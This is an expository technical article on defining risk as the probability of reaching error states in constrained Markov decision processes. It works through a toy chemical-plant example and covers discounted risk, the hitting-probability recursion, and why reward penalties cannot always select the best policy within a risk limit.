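# Risk as the probability of entering an error state in constrained Markov decision processes

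## Markov decision processes, policies and expected return

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. At each step, a decision-maker, called the agent, observes the state of a process and picks an action. The agent then receives a numerical reward, and the process moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. The agent usually aims to collect as much reward as possible on average. The model comes from 1950s operations research. It underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error.

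A policy (a rule for choosing actions) can have a high expected return and still often lead to a state nobody wants, such as an explosion. One remedy is to designate such states as error states and define the risk of a policy as the probability of ever entering one. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose risk stays within a limit set by the user. Geibel (2001) proposed this definition in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, and Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) developed it in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. The limit on risk is the only condition they add to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), but it removes some of the properties that make ordinary MDPs easy to solve, so the ordinary case comes first.

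### A chemical plant as an MDP

Geibel and Wysotzki motivate their definition of risk with a chemical plant, where the return corresponds to the plant's yield and the danger is an explosion. A toy version with invented numbers introduces the terms. Each step lasts one day. The plant has four states x: normal, hot, shut down and exploded. In the normal and hot states, the operator chooses between two actions u.

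| State x | Action u | Yield that day (tonnes) | State on the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | low heat | 2 | normal, for certain |
| normal | full heat | 4 | normal with probability 0.8, hot with 0.2 |
| hot | keep running | 4 | normal with probability 0.9, exploded with 0.1 |
| hot | stop | 0 | shut down, for certain |

The last column gives the transition probabilities, p(x′ | x, u), the chance of each next state x′ after action u in state x. They depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. Whether this condition holds depends on the modeller's choice of states as well as on the plant. If a hot plant were more likely to explode on its second hot day than on its first, "hot" would be too coarse a state, and the modeller would have to split it in two.

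The reward, r(x, u), is the yield. Shut down and exploded are terminal states, so the process ends there with no further reward. In this table, the operator loses only the yield of later days after an explosion, because the reward does not include damage or injury.

The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole run. Most work on MDPs discounts it, which means that a reward t steps in the future counts only γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

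return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a tonne produced in ten days counts for about 0.35 tonnes today, and a tonne in sixty days for about 0.002. Discounting can express impatience or interest rates, but it also keeps the return finite when production never stops. A plant on low heat produces 2 tonnes a day for ever, so its undiscounted return is infinite, while its discounted return is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 tonnes.

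An undiscounted sum (γ = 1) can still be finite if the process is certain to end. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give a crude bound. Suppose that within any m steps the process has at least a probability p of reaching a terminal state, whatever the agent does, and that no single reward exceeds R in size. The agent then collects at most mR in the first m steps, at most (1 − p)mR on average in the next m, and so on, and these limits add up to mR/p. If the chance of ending is at least 0.2 in every ten days and the reward is at most 4 tonnes a day, the bound is 200 tonnes. The toy plant fails the condition because low heat never ends the run. The undiscounted case matters here because Geibel's risk is undiscounted, even where the return is discounted.

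### Policies and their values

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value V(x) of a policy is the expected return when the process starts in state x and the agent follows the policy from then on. For a policy that always takes the same action u in state x, the value satisfies

V(x) = r(x, u) + γ · Σ p(x′ | x, u) · V(x′),

where the sum runs over all next states x′ and terminal states have value 0. In words, the value of today's state is today's reward plus the discounted average value of tomorrow's state.

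If the operator uses full heat in the normal state and keeps running when the plant is hot, the two equations are V(normal) = 4 + 0.9 · [0.8 · V(normal) + 0.2 · V(hot)] and V(hot) = 4 + 0.9 · 0.9 · V(normal). Solving them gives V(normal) ≈ 35.2 and V(hot) ≈ 32.5. This is one of four simple policies of this kind for the toy plant.

| When normal | When hot | V(normal) | V(hot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low heat | stop | 20.0 | 0 |
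| low heat | keep running | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| full heat | stop | 14.3 | 0 |
| full heat | keep running | 35.2 | 32.5 |

The last policy has by far the highest expected return, but it is certain to blow up the plant eventually. It keeps producing hot days, each with a one-in-ten chance of explosion. The explosion comes after sixty days on average, when discounting has reduced the value of the lost yield to almost nothing, so an operator who correctly maximises expected return will still choose this policy. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned reinforcement learning researchers that expected value can be a dangerous criterion and offered algorithms for an alternative based on the worst case.

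The action-value function Q(x, u) gives the expected return when the agent takes action u in state x once and follows the policy afterwards. For the best policy of the toy plant, Q(normal, full heat) is 35.2 and Q(normal, low heat) is 2 + 0.9 · 35.2, or about 33.7. One day of low heat would therefore reduce the expected return by only 1.5 tonnes. An agent that knows the Q-values of a best policy can act well without knowing anything else about the plant, since it only has to pick the action with the largest Q-value in its current state.

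### Why an ordinary MDP needs only simple policies

The four policies in the table are deterministic, because they fix one action in each state, and stationary, because the action depends only on the current state. A policy need not have either property. A randomised policy chooses the action by chance, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to use full heat. A history-dependent policy may also use the past, as in "keep running on the first hot day, stop on the second". The number of history-dependent policies grows without limit as the run gets longer, so if the best policy could be any of them, searching for it would be impractical.

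In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, some deterministic stationary policy is best from every state at once. Watkins and Dayan take the existence of a best stationary policy from dynamic programming, the standard body of methods for solving a known MDP.

Remembering earlier states doesn't help the agent, because the probabilities of everything still to come depend only on the current state. The best continuation from "hot" is the same however the plant became hot. Choosing actions at random doesn't help either. If an agent picks full heat with probability q and low heat otherwise, its expected return from that choice is the weighted average of the two Q-values, which can't exceed the larger one. Improving the action in one state also never lowers the value of another. A better action in the hot state raises V(hot), and this can't lower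 the value of the states that lead there, because V(hot) enters their equations with a non-negative weight. The agent can therefore take the best action in every state, and the resulting policy is optimal from any starting state. Geibel notes in a later paper that if a fixed probability distribution selects the starting state, any optimal deterministic stationary policy also maximises the average value over that distribution.

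With a limit on the probability of explosion, each step of this argument fails. Suppose the plant starts hot and the owner accepts at most a 5% chance that it ever explodes. A deterministic operator must stop at once, for a return of 0, because a single day of running carries a 10% chance of explosion. An operator who tosses a coin to decide whether to stop or keep running, and uses low heat ever after, keeps the chance of explosion at 5% and raises the expected return to 10.1 tonnes.

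A policy's risk also depends on the starting state. The policy "low heat when normal, keep running when hot" carries no risk for a plant that starts in the normal state, because on low heat it never becomes hot, but it breaks the 5% limit for a plant that starts hot. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore note that the constrained problem can require randomised policies that depend on the starting state.

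Problems of this kind are called constrained MDPs. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a constrained MDP as an MDP with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what policies may do. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for a family of problems that includes constrained MDPs, no single stationary reward function can in general reduce the problem to a standard MDP.

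### Learning the values by trial and error

An engineer who knows the transition probabilities can compute the best policy directly. Often nobody knows them. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the Q-values of a best policy from experience alone, without first building a model of the process. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking action u in state x, receiving reward r and seeing the next state x′, it changes one entry:

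Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) · Q(x, u) + α · [r + γ · max Q(x′, u′)],

where the maximum runs over the actions u′ open in x′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the new observation shifts the old estimate.

Suppose the table has 30 for full heat in the normal state, 20 for running on in the hot state and 0 for stopping there. The operator applies full heat, gets 4 tonnes, and finds the plant hot. The bracket equals 4 + 0.9 · 20 = 22, which is less than the 30 in the table. With α = 0.1 the new entry is 0.9 · 30 + 0.1 · 22 = 29.2. One bad day lowers the estimate only a little, and over many days the estimate gets close to the true average.

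Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry shrink at a suitable speed. The rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of 1/(n + 1) at the n-th trial satisfies both requirements. The result extends to undiscounted processes that are certain to end. It applies to a table with a separate entry for each value, and Watkins had shown that the method may fail to converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways.

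The second condition is a problem for a plant that can explode. To learn how dangerous it is to run hot, the agent has to run hot repeatedly, which should be done only in a simulator.

### Where the idea of a risk limit came from

Capping a probability is a much older idea than reinforcement learning. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, proposed a method for planning over time under uncertainty. Their 1963 paper, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, allows the planner to violate a constraint, but only up to a specified probability. Under certain conditions, the problem has an equivalent with no randomness. For example, if demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, stock covers demand with probability 0.95 when it is at least 116.4.

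Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, studied joint chance constraints, which require several random conditions to hold together with at least a given probability. Such a constraint is much stricter than the same limit on each condition separately. If a plant is safe on each day with probability 0.99, independently of the other days, it is safe throughout a hundred days with a probability of only about 0.37. A limit on the chance of ever entering an error state is a joint constraint over the whole run.

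Research on automated planning arrived at a similar idea. In the mid-1990s, Goldman and Boddy described planners that look for a plan whose probability of reaching the goal is at least 1 − ε, with ε supplied by the user, in *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (posted online in 2013). They granted that maximising expected utility was ideally the right approach. But they noted that people who engineer risky systems often find it infeasible or undesirable to assign a utility to every outcome, and instead specify a bound on failure over some period of use.

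Goldman and Boddy give the example of a skier who can reach one of two resorts by road. A blizzard has probability 0.1, and each road is open with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise. Each road is therefore closed about 9% of the time, and a planner that treats the roads as independent would estimate a 0.8% chance that both are closed. But a blizzard tends to close both roads. If they are independent once the weather is known, the true figure is 8.1%, about ten times as high, so a plan that seems to meet a 5% risk limit exceeds it. Goldman and Boddy's simplest repair is to add the blizzard to the state description, as the Markov condition requires of any MDP. They concede that this becomes unwieldy with many dependencies and fails when the agent cannot observe the common cause.

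An ε-safe planner stops once the plan is safe enough. Fulkerson, Littman and Keim (1998), whose work Geibel and Wysotzki discuss as a forerunner, added cost as a second criterion. They defined safety as the probability of reaching a goal state and looked for the lowest-cost plan that is safe enough. In a task that always ends either at the goal or in an error, safety equals 1 minus risk. If a run can continue forever, safety can be lower than that. For example, a plant that starts in the normal state and stays on low heat has no risk, but its safety is also zero because it never reaches a goal.

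Geibel defined risk in terms of the dangerous states themselves, which he called "fatal states" in 2001, so he needed no goal. He distinguished this definition from the usual sense of risk in reinforcement learning, which mostly concerned the variance of the return. He combined a discounted value with an undiscounted risk in one constrained MDP. In their 2005 paper, Geibel and Wysotzki used the term "error states" instead and expressed the risk as a second expected return with its own rewards. In their survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández (2015) listed the probability of visiting error states as a separate optimisation criterion, alongside those based on the variance or the worst outcome of the return.

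## Error states and the probability of entering them

### The definition

The toy plant has two terminal states, an explosion and a harmless shutdown. Geibel and Wysotzki distinguish such endings by having the designer choose a set Φ of error states and a disjoint set Γ of harmless terminal states. A run ends when it reaches a state in either set. In the plant, Φ contains only "exploded" and Γ contains only "shut down". The normal and hot states are in neither set.

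Definition 4.1 of their paper gives the risk of a state x under a policy:

ρ(x) = P(some state of the run x₀, x₁, x₂, … lies in Φ, given that x₀ = x).

The starting state is part of the run, so ρ(x) = 1 for every x in Φ. The risk is 0 in Γ, because the run has ended without an error. In every other state, the risk depends on the policy. The formula doesn't include rewards, so doubling the price of the product doesn't change a policy's risk. It doesn't include the time of the error either, so an explosion tomorrow counts the same as one in ten years.

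The same probability, ρ, is called a "reachability probability" in formal verification and a "hitting probability" in probability theory. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a method that overrides a learning agent's dangerous actions. The agent is required to stay safe with probability at least 1 − ω from every initial state, which means ρ ≤ ω in each of those states.

### Risk as an expected sum

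Methods for solving MDPs work on expected sums of rewards, so Geibel and Wysotzki rewrite the probability of entering an error state as such a sum. They add an artificial state, η, to the model. A process that has reached Φ or Γ moves to η on the next step and stays there. In addition to the reward, they define a cost r̄, which is 1 on the step from an error state to η and 0 on every other step.

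Suppose two runs of the plant both start hot. In the first, the plant cools down, heats up again and explodes, so the states are hot, normal, hot, exploded, η, η and so on. The costs are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, …, which sum to 1. In the second, the operator stops the plant, so the states are hot, shut down, η, η and so on, and every cost is 0. No run can reach a sum of 2, because the process incurs a cost only when it leaves an error state, and it can't leave η afterwards.

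Proposition 4.1 states that the expected sum of these costs, without discounting, is the risk:

ρ(x) = E[r̄₀ + r̄₁ + r̄₂ + … | x₀ = x].

For the proof, let R̄ be the sum of the costs in a run. R̄ is 1 if the run enters an error state and 0 if it doesn't, so E[R̄] = 1 · P(R̄ = 1) + 0 · P(R̄ = 0) = P(R̄ = 1), which is ρ(x). The cost is counted when a run leaves an error state rather than when it enters one, because a run that starts in an error state never enters it from outside but does leave it exactly once.

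### Computing the risk of a policy

As an expected sum, risk satisfies the same kind of equation as the value V, only without a reward and without a discount factor. If the policy takes action u in a state x outside Φ and Γ, then

ρ(x) = Σ p(x′ | x, u) · ρ(x′),

with ρ = 1 on Φ and ρ = 0 on Γ. Today's risk is the average of tomorrow's.

Suppose that from a state A, a policy reaches the goal with probability 0.80, stays in A with probability 0.15 and enters an error state with probability 0.05. The goal belongs to Γ. The equation is then

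ρ(A) = 0.80 · 0 + 0.15 · ρ(A) + 0.05 · 1,

so ρ(A) = 0.05/0.85, or about 0.059. This is more than the 0.05 of a single step, because the process faces the danger again each time it stays in A. With a risk threshold ω of 0.05, the policy isn't feasible, even though no single step carries a larger chance of error than 0.05.

The risk of an action, ρ(x, u), is the probability of an error if the agent takes u once in state x and follows the policy afterwards. It equals Σ p(x′ | x, u) · ρ(x′) and is the counterpart of the action-value function Q. A randomised policy's risk is the average of its actions' risks, weighted by the probability of choosing each action. Suppose the operator tosses a coin in the hot state to decide whether to stop or run on, and uses low heat afterwards. Stopping has risk 0 and running on has risk 0.1, so the policy's risk in the hot state is 0.05.

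To make the risk as small as possible, the agent picks the action with the lowest risk in every state. The minimum risk ρ* satisfies

ρ*(x) = min over u of Σ p(x′ | x, u) · ρ*(x′).

In the plant, an operator who always stops when the plant is hot never causes an explosion, so ρ* is 0 in both the normal and the hot state. Both heat settings are then equally safe in the normal state, although low heat is worth 20.0 tonnes and full heat only 14.3. Minimum risk is therefore little help in deciding how to run the plant well, but it determines whether the owner's limit is achievable. If ρ*(x) is above ω, no policy is feasible from x.

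### Policies that can loop for ever

The recursion can have more than one solution. Under the policy "low heat when normal, keep running when hot", a normal plant stays normal, so its equation is ρ(normal) = ρ(normal), which is true for every number. For example, setting ρ(normal) to 0.5 gives ρ(hot) = 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55, and both equations hold. The correct values are ρ(normal) = 0 and ρ(hot) = 0.1, because a plant that stays normal for ever never explodes. The equation for the value V, V(normal) = 2 + 0.9 · V(normal), has only one solution because it contains a discount factor.

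The probability of entering an error state is the smallest non-negative solution to the hitting-probability equations. Sangalli, Reubsaet and colleagues (2025) state this for Markov chains in *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, and an MDP under a stationary policy is a Markov chain.

To see why, let ρₖ(x) be the probability of an error within k steps. ρ₀ is 1 on Φ and 0 elsewhere, and applying the recursion to ρₖ gives ρₖ₊₁. For state A, the first four values are 0, 0.05, 0.0575 and 0.0586, and they rise towards 0.0588. Any non-negative solution g of the recursion is 1 on Φ, so it is at least as large as ρ₀ everywhere. Averaging preserves this order, so g is also at least as large as ρ₁, then ρ₂, and in the limit ρ. In any larger solution, some runs that go on forever without an error are counted as errors.

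The minimum risk ρ* is likewise the smallest solution of its own recursion. A policy that takes a minimising action in every state attains ρ*. Since ρ* solves this policy's recursion and the policy's risk is the smallest solution, its risk is at most ρ*. No policy has a risk below ρ*, so the two are equal.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) notes that linear programming can compute ρ* in polynomial time but is slow on large models, so in practice people start from ρ₀ and iterate. Stopping early gives a value that is too low, whereas a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. A guess that is 1 on Φ and doesn't increase anywhere when the recursion is applied once is such a bound, by the same argument about order. For state A, the guess 0.06 gives 0.05 + 0.15 · 0.06 = 0.059, which is below 0.06. This shows that the risk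 is at most 0.06 without solving the equation.

An *end component* is a set of states in which some policy can keep the process forever. If an MDP has no end components apart from its terminal states, the recursion has a unique solution and the iteration converges to it from any first guess, according to *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025). An engineer can check for end components in polynomial time and remove them. When the aim is minimum risk, the engineer merges each one into a harmless terminal state, because a policy that keeps the process there never enters an error state. In the plant, the normal state on low heat is an end component, and merging it with "shut down" immediately gives ρ*(normal) = 0.

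All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Sangalli and colleagues study the case where they are only known to lie within a set, which gives a lower and an upper probability. If the chance of an error from A lies between 0.03 and 0.07 and the chance of staying is 0.15, the risk lies between 0.035 and 0.082.

### How long the run lasts

If each step has a 0.001 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.10 over 100 steps, about 0.63 over 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and 1 if the run never ends. A statement such as "this policy has a risk of 10%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the policy will run.

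The probability of an explosion grows in the same way under the plant policy with the highest return, "full heat when normal, keep running when hot". Starting from normal, it is 0.14 within ten days, 0.82 within a hundred days and 0.998 within a year. The undiscounted recursion gives the limit directly. Its two equations are ρ(normal) = 0.8 · ρ(normal) + 0.2 · ρ(hot) and ρ(hot) = 0.1 + 0.9 · ρ(normal), and their only solution is 1 for both states.

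A lemma in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains why the risk is 1 in so many cases. Suppose a Markov chain has n states and its smallest positive transition probability is δ. From any given state, the chain either can't reach a target set or reaches it within n steps with probability at least δⁿ. So if an error remains possible from every state the process can reach, each block of n steps has at least this probability of an error. The probability of avoiding an error for k blocks is at most (1 − δⁿ)ᵏ, which shrinks to 0 as k grows. The risk is therefore 1, even though δⁿ may be tiny and the first error may take a very long time.

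In a finite model, the risk can therefore be below 1 only if the process can reach a harmless terminal state, as it can from A, or a region from which no error is possible, such as the normal state on low heat. Many physical systems have no such region. If a temperature is subject to normally distributed disturbances, one of them will eventually push it out of any fixed band. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) note in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe over an infinite run is zero.

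They therefore fix the number of steps N in advance and limit the probability of an error within those N steps. The recursion is the same as for ρₖ, except that k is now the number of steps that remain, and the best action can depend on k as well as on the state. The designer then has to choose N, which matters as much as the choice of ω. If the chance of an error is the same at every step, a limit of 5% over 1,000 steps allows a chance of about 0.00005 per step, while the same limit over 100 steps allows about 0.0005.

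### Discounted risk

Geibel and Wysotzki also consider a discounted version of risk:

ργ(x) = E[r̄₀ + γr̄₁ + γ²r̄₂ + … | x₀ = x].

With discounting, an error at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1. If γ = 0.99, an error certain to occur at step 100 counts as only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Discounted risk is never larger than risk and can be much smaller. The plant policy with full heat and no stopping is certain to end in an explosion, but from the normal state its discounted risk is about 0.12 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.62 at γ = 0.99. An owner who limited discounted risk to 15% would accept this policy at γ = 0.9.

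Discounting is still useful because the recursion becomes ργ(x) = γ · Σ p(x′ | x, u) · ργ(x′) outside Φ and Γ, which has only one bounded solution. For the normal plant on low heat, this is ργ(normal) = 0.9 · ργ(normal), which only 0 satisfies. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains the corresponding result for the discounted value of arriving safely in a chosen set of states, and a proof that discounting doesn't change which states have a value of zero. Likewise, discounted risk is zero exactly where risk is zero, because γᵗ is positive for every t. An owner who tolerates no error can therefore use discounted risk in place of risk, but discounting causes problems when the limit is above zero.

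Discounted risk, ργ, is also a true probability, that of an error occurring before a random stopping time. Suppose that after each step a run stops with probability 1 − γ, independently of the process. The run is still going at step t with probability γᵗ, so an error due at step t occurs before the stop with probability γᵗ, which is exactly what it contributes to discounted risk. At γ = 0.9, the plant's discounted risk of 0.12 is the chance that it explodes before a stop that comes after nine days on average. At γ = 0.99, the average is 99 days.

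Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove the equality by averaging over run lengths. Let Fₕ be the probability that an error state occurs among x₀, …, xₕ. By the argument of Proposition 4.1, Fₕ = E[r̄₀ + … + r̄ₕ]. A run that stops at random has length h with probability (1 − γ)γʰ, so its probability of an error is

(1 − γ) · Σₕ γʰ · Fₕ = (1 − γ) · Σₕ γʰ · E[r̄₀ + … + r̄ₕ].

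Each cost r̄ₜ appears in the terms for every h from t upwards, so its total weight is (1 − γ)(γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + …) = γᵗ. The expression therefore equals E[Σₜ γᵗr̄ₜ], the discounted risk. The equality is exact when states are counted up to step h, as Wagener and colleagues do in their appendix. Their main text counts states only up to step h − 1, which would leave an extra factor of γ.

The idea predates its use in safe reinforcement learning. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses the same random time to interpret discounting in a problem where the process should reach a target before it dies out. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) interprets the discounted safety value as the complementary probability, that no violation occurs before the random end time.

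Whether it makes sense to limit discounted risk depends on whether something really stops the run with probability 1 − γ at each step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) lists real examples of stopping, such as someone shutting down a robot or an engine failing in bad weather, but cautions that a constant γ may be inaccurate if the chance of stopping depends on the state or the action. Operators, for example, are surely more likely to shut down a hot plant than a normal one. Often the designer chooses γ to suit the return, without regard to safety. A γ of 0.99 then implies an average run of about 100 steps, even for a machine meant to last for 100,000. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a constraint of this kind covers survival averaged over a random horizon and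 does not guarantee safety at each point in time.

If runs have a known maximum length, the damage is limited. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contains a general bound for events that must happen by step H if they happen at all. Applied to errors, it reads

γᴴ · ρ ≤ ργ ≤ ρ.

For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the risk is at most 2.7 times the discounted risk, so a designer who wants ρ ≤ 0.05 can require ργ ≤ 0.018. For H = 1,000, the factor is about 23,000 and the bound is useless. Raising γ to 0.9999 lowers the factor to about 1.1. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid the problem with a different discounting rule, which gives every run with a violation the same cost regardless of when the violation occurs.

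### Errors that do not end the run

Geibel and Wysotzki's application is a tank with random inflows, upstream of a distillation column. The tank level can leave its permitted range and come back an hour later, but they count any violation of the tank's constraints as an error and artificially end the run at the first one. Ending the run early doesn't affect the risk, because later violations can't change whether the run contains one. It does affect the return, which leaves out the rewards that would have followed.

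If that later return matters, the run has to continue and the state has to record whether an error has occurred. Otherwise a tank back within its range can have the same state as one that never left it. Schmid and colleagues show that adding one bit, b, to the state is enough. It is 1 as long as every state so far, including the first, has been safe, and 0 from the first violation onward. The pair (x, b) satisfies the Markov condition again, and the expected value of b at the end of the run is 1 − ρ. To express risk as a sum of costs, the designer assigns a cost of 1 only when b drops to 0, or at the start if the first state is already an error. A cost of 1 at every visit to an error state would measure the expected number of visits instead, which can exceed 1.

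The extra bit at most doubles the number of states. It also lets the policy behave differently after an error than before it.

Goodall and Belardinelli extend the idea to errors that consist of a pattern over several steps. Suppose one hot day is acceptable but two in a row count as an error. The model's state must then include whether the plant is not hot, hot for the first day, or hot for the second day running. A small automaton, a machine with finitely many memory states, tracks this alongside the process, and an error occurs when the automaton reaches a designated state. The combined model has at most as many states as the number of process states multiplied by the number of automaton states. This works only for requirements whose violation becomes certain after finitely many steps. A requirement that the plant receive maintenance within 90 days qualifies, but a requirement that it receive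 maintenance at some point does not, because there is always time left to do it.

### What to designate as an error

The mathematics works for any set of error states Φ, so the meaning of a risk limit depends on which states the designer includes. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) restricts error states to terminal states that involve damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. The error states in its four test tasks involve car crashes, a falling pole, helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies.

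The designer only has to label the harmful states, because the recursion computes the risk of the states that lead to them. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) describes irrecoverable states, which aren't unsafe in themselves but from which the agent inevitably reaches an unsafe state. A car on ice a few metres from a wall would be an example. Such a state has risk 1 under every policy, even without a label of its own. Goodall and Belardinelli likewise stress that a state without an "unsafe" label can still carry a high and unavoidable risk, and they treat a state as safe only if its risk is below a threshold. Discounting lowers the risk computed for states many steps before the harm. If a crash comes 20 steps after the last chance to avoid it, the discounted risk at that point is only 0.12 at γ = 0.9.

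Labelling warning signs as errors can lead to a worse policy. Suppose an engineer adds "hot" to Φ. The policy "full heat when normal, stop when hot" never causes an explosion, but it is certain to make the plant hot at some point, so its risk rises from 0 to 1. The constraint now limits the probability that the plant gets hot, although the owner only wanted to limit the probability of an explosion.

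Sometimes nobody can list the error states in advance. García and Fernández observe that an agent exploring at random would have to visit an undesirable state before anyone could label it. They therefore assign a state risk 1 if it is further than a set distance from every state in the agent's memory, and risk 0 otherwise. This measures unfamiliarity rather than the probability of harm, and an unfamiliar state may be safe. However, the agent can apply the measure before its first accident.

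All states in Φ count equally. If the set contains both an explosion and a blown fuse, a policy with a 4% chance of an explosion and no chance of a blown fuse has the same risk as a policy with the figures reversed, and an agent that maximises expected return under a 5% limit will pick whichever has the higher return. The designer can avoid this by defining several sets of error states, each with its own cost signal and limit, for example one in a million for explosions and 5% for blown fuses. The chance of at least one error is then no more than the sum of the two risks. The limits can still interact, because an explosion ends the run, so no fuse can blow later. A policy can therefore lower its risk of blown fuses by causing more explosions, and only the separate limit on explosions prevents this.

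## How this risk differs from expected return and from other measures of risk

The usual way to keep a learning agent away from dangerous states is a penalty, a large negative reward for entering an error state. The agent still maximises expected return, so the designer needs no second criterion and can use every standard method for MDPs. Geibel and Wysotzki grant that an agent with a high penalty will generally avoid error states, but they prefer a limit on risk for two reasons. The designer doesn't know how much risk remains under a given penalty, and it seems inappropriate to count harm to people as a negative reward in the return. A third problem is that sometimes no penalty leads to the policy the owner wants.

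### Three routes and one penalty

Suppose a delivery vehicle can reach its destination by three routes. The expected return V for each route includes runs that end in an error, but doesn't yet subtract a penalty for the error. Without discounting, a penalty c reduces the expected return to V − cρ, where ρ is the risk. The last four columns show this value for four sizes of penalty.

| Route | V | ρ | c = 20 | c = 40 | c = 50 | c = 100 |
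|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 10 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| middle | 7 | 0.04 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| long | 6 | 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

If the owner accepts a risk of at most ω = 0.05, the short route is ruled out and the middle route is the best single route left. But the middle route beats the short one only if the penalty c is above 3/0.06 = 50, and it beats the long one only if c is below 1/0.03, or about 33.3. No value of c satisfies both conditions. The short and long routes tie at c = 4/0.09, or about 44.4, so the vehicle takes the short route for any smaller penalty and the long route for any larger one.

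In a plot with risk on the horizontal axis and expected return on the vertical axis, the straight line from the long route to the short route has a height of 7.33 at a risk of 0.04. The middle route has that risk but returns only 7, so it lies below the line. Maximising V − cρ is equivalent to lowering a line of slope c from above until it touches one of the points. The lowered line can't touch a point that lies below the line between two others, so no penalty c selects the middle route. If the middle route returned 8 instead of 7, any penalty between 33.3 and 66.7 would select it.

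Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state in *Position* the general rule that fixed penalties reach only points of a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, which here is the upper boundary formed by such straight lines. To check whether the desired point lies there, the designer would have to know the curve around the limit, which requires solving the constrained problem first.

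*Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) gives a similar example with three actions and a risk limit equal to 0.004 times the expected reward. Penalties below 125 lead to the riskiest action and penalties above 125 to the safest. No penalty leads to the best action within the limit. Ayton and Williams credit Undurti and How (2010) with showing that such cases exist. This shortcoming of penalties matters most when the vehicle has to stick to one route, because choosing at random between the short and long routes can give a higher expected return than the middle route at the same risk.

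### The risk that remains under a penalty

In the toy plant, the policy "full heat when normal, keep running when hot" has a value of 35.2 tonnes from the normal state and is certain to end in an explosion. Suppose an engineer adds a penalty of 120 tonnes for an explosion, equal to sixty days' output on low heat, and applies it on the same step as the cost r̄. The agent's policy doesn't change. The explosion usually comes late, so discounting shrinks the penalty along with the lost yield. The policy's discounted risk is 0.121, so the penalty reduces its value by only 14.5 tonnes, to 20.7, which is still above the 20.0 tonnes for low heat.

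With a penalty of 130 tonnes, the value falls to 19.5 and the agent switches to low heat permanently. The risk from the normal state therefore drops from 1 to 0 at a penalty between 120 and 130 tonnes, and an engineer could not tell this from the penalty alone.

In a discounted return, then, a penalty subtracts a multiple of the discounted risk. Geibel and Wysotzki use this connection in their learning method, which maximises ξV − ρ, where ξ is the weight on value. They note that if both terms have the same discount factor, this has the same effect as a penalty of 1/ξ. With a fixed weight, their objective therefore can't select the middle route either. Unlike an ordinary penalty, their method also estimates the risk separately, and the agent compares this estimate with ω.

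Every penalty corresponds to some limit on risk. If a policy maximises V − cρ, no policy with the same or lower risk can have a higher V, because it would then also have a higher V − cρ. The policy is therefore the best one for a limit equal to its own risk. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a result of this kind for limits on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget. However, the permitted probability depends on the penalty, and the designer learns it only after solving the problem. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) also notes that each set of penalty coefficients has its own optimal solution.

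In practice, designers look for a suitable penalty coefficient by trial and error. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and the search for the right coefficient took seven full training runs. In a second test, they required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the other six gave 75% or more. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training, tested with the same 20 values as step sizes, met the target for 15 of them. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed coefficient that worked. Neither test involves error states, but the designer has the same difficulty there, because the coefficient sets how much return to trade for a reduction in risk,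 while the requirement limits the risk itself.

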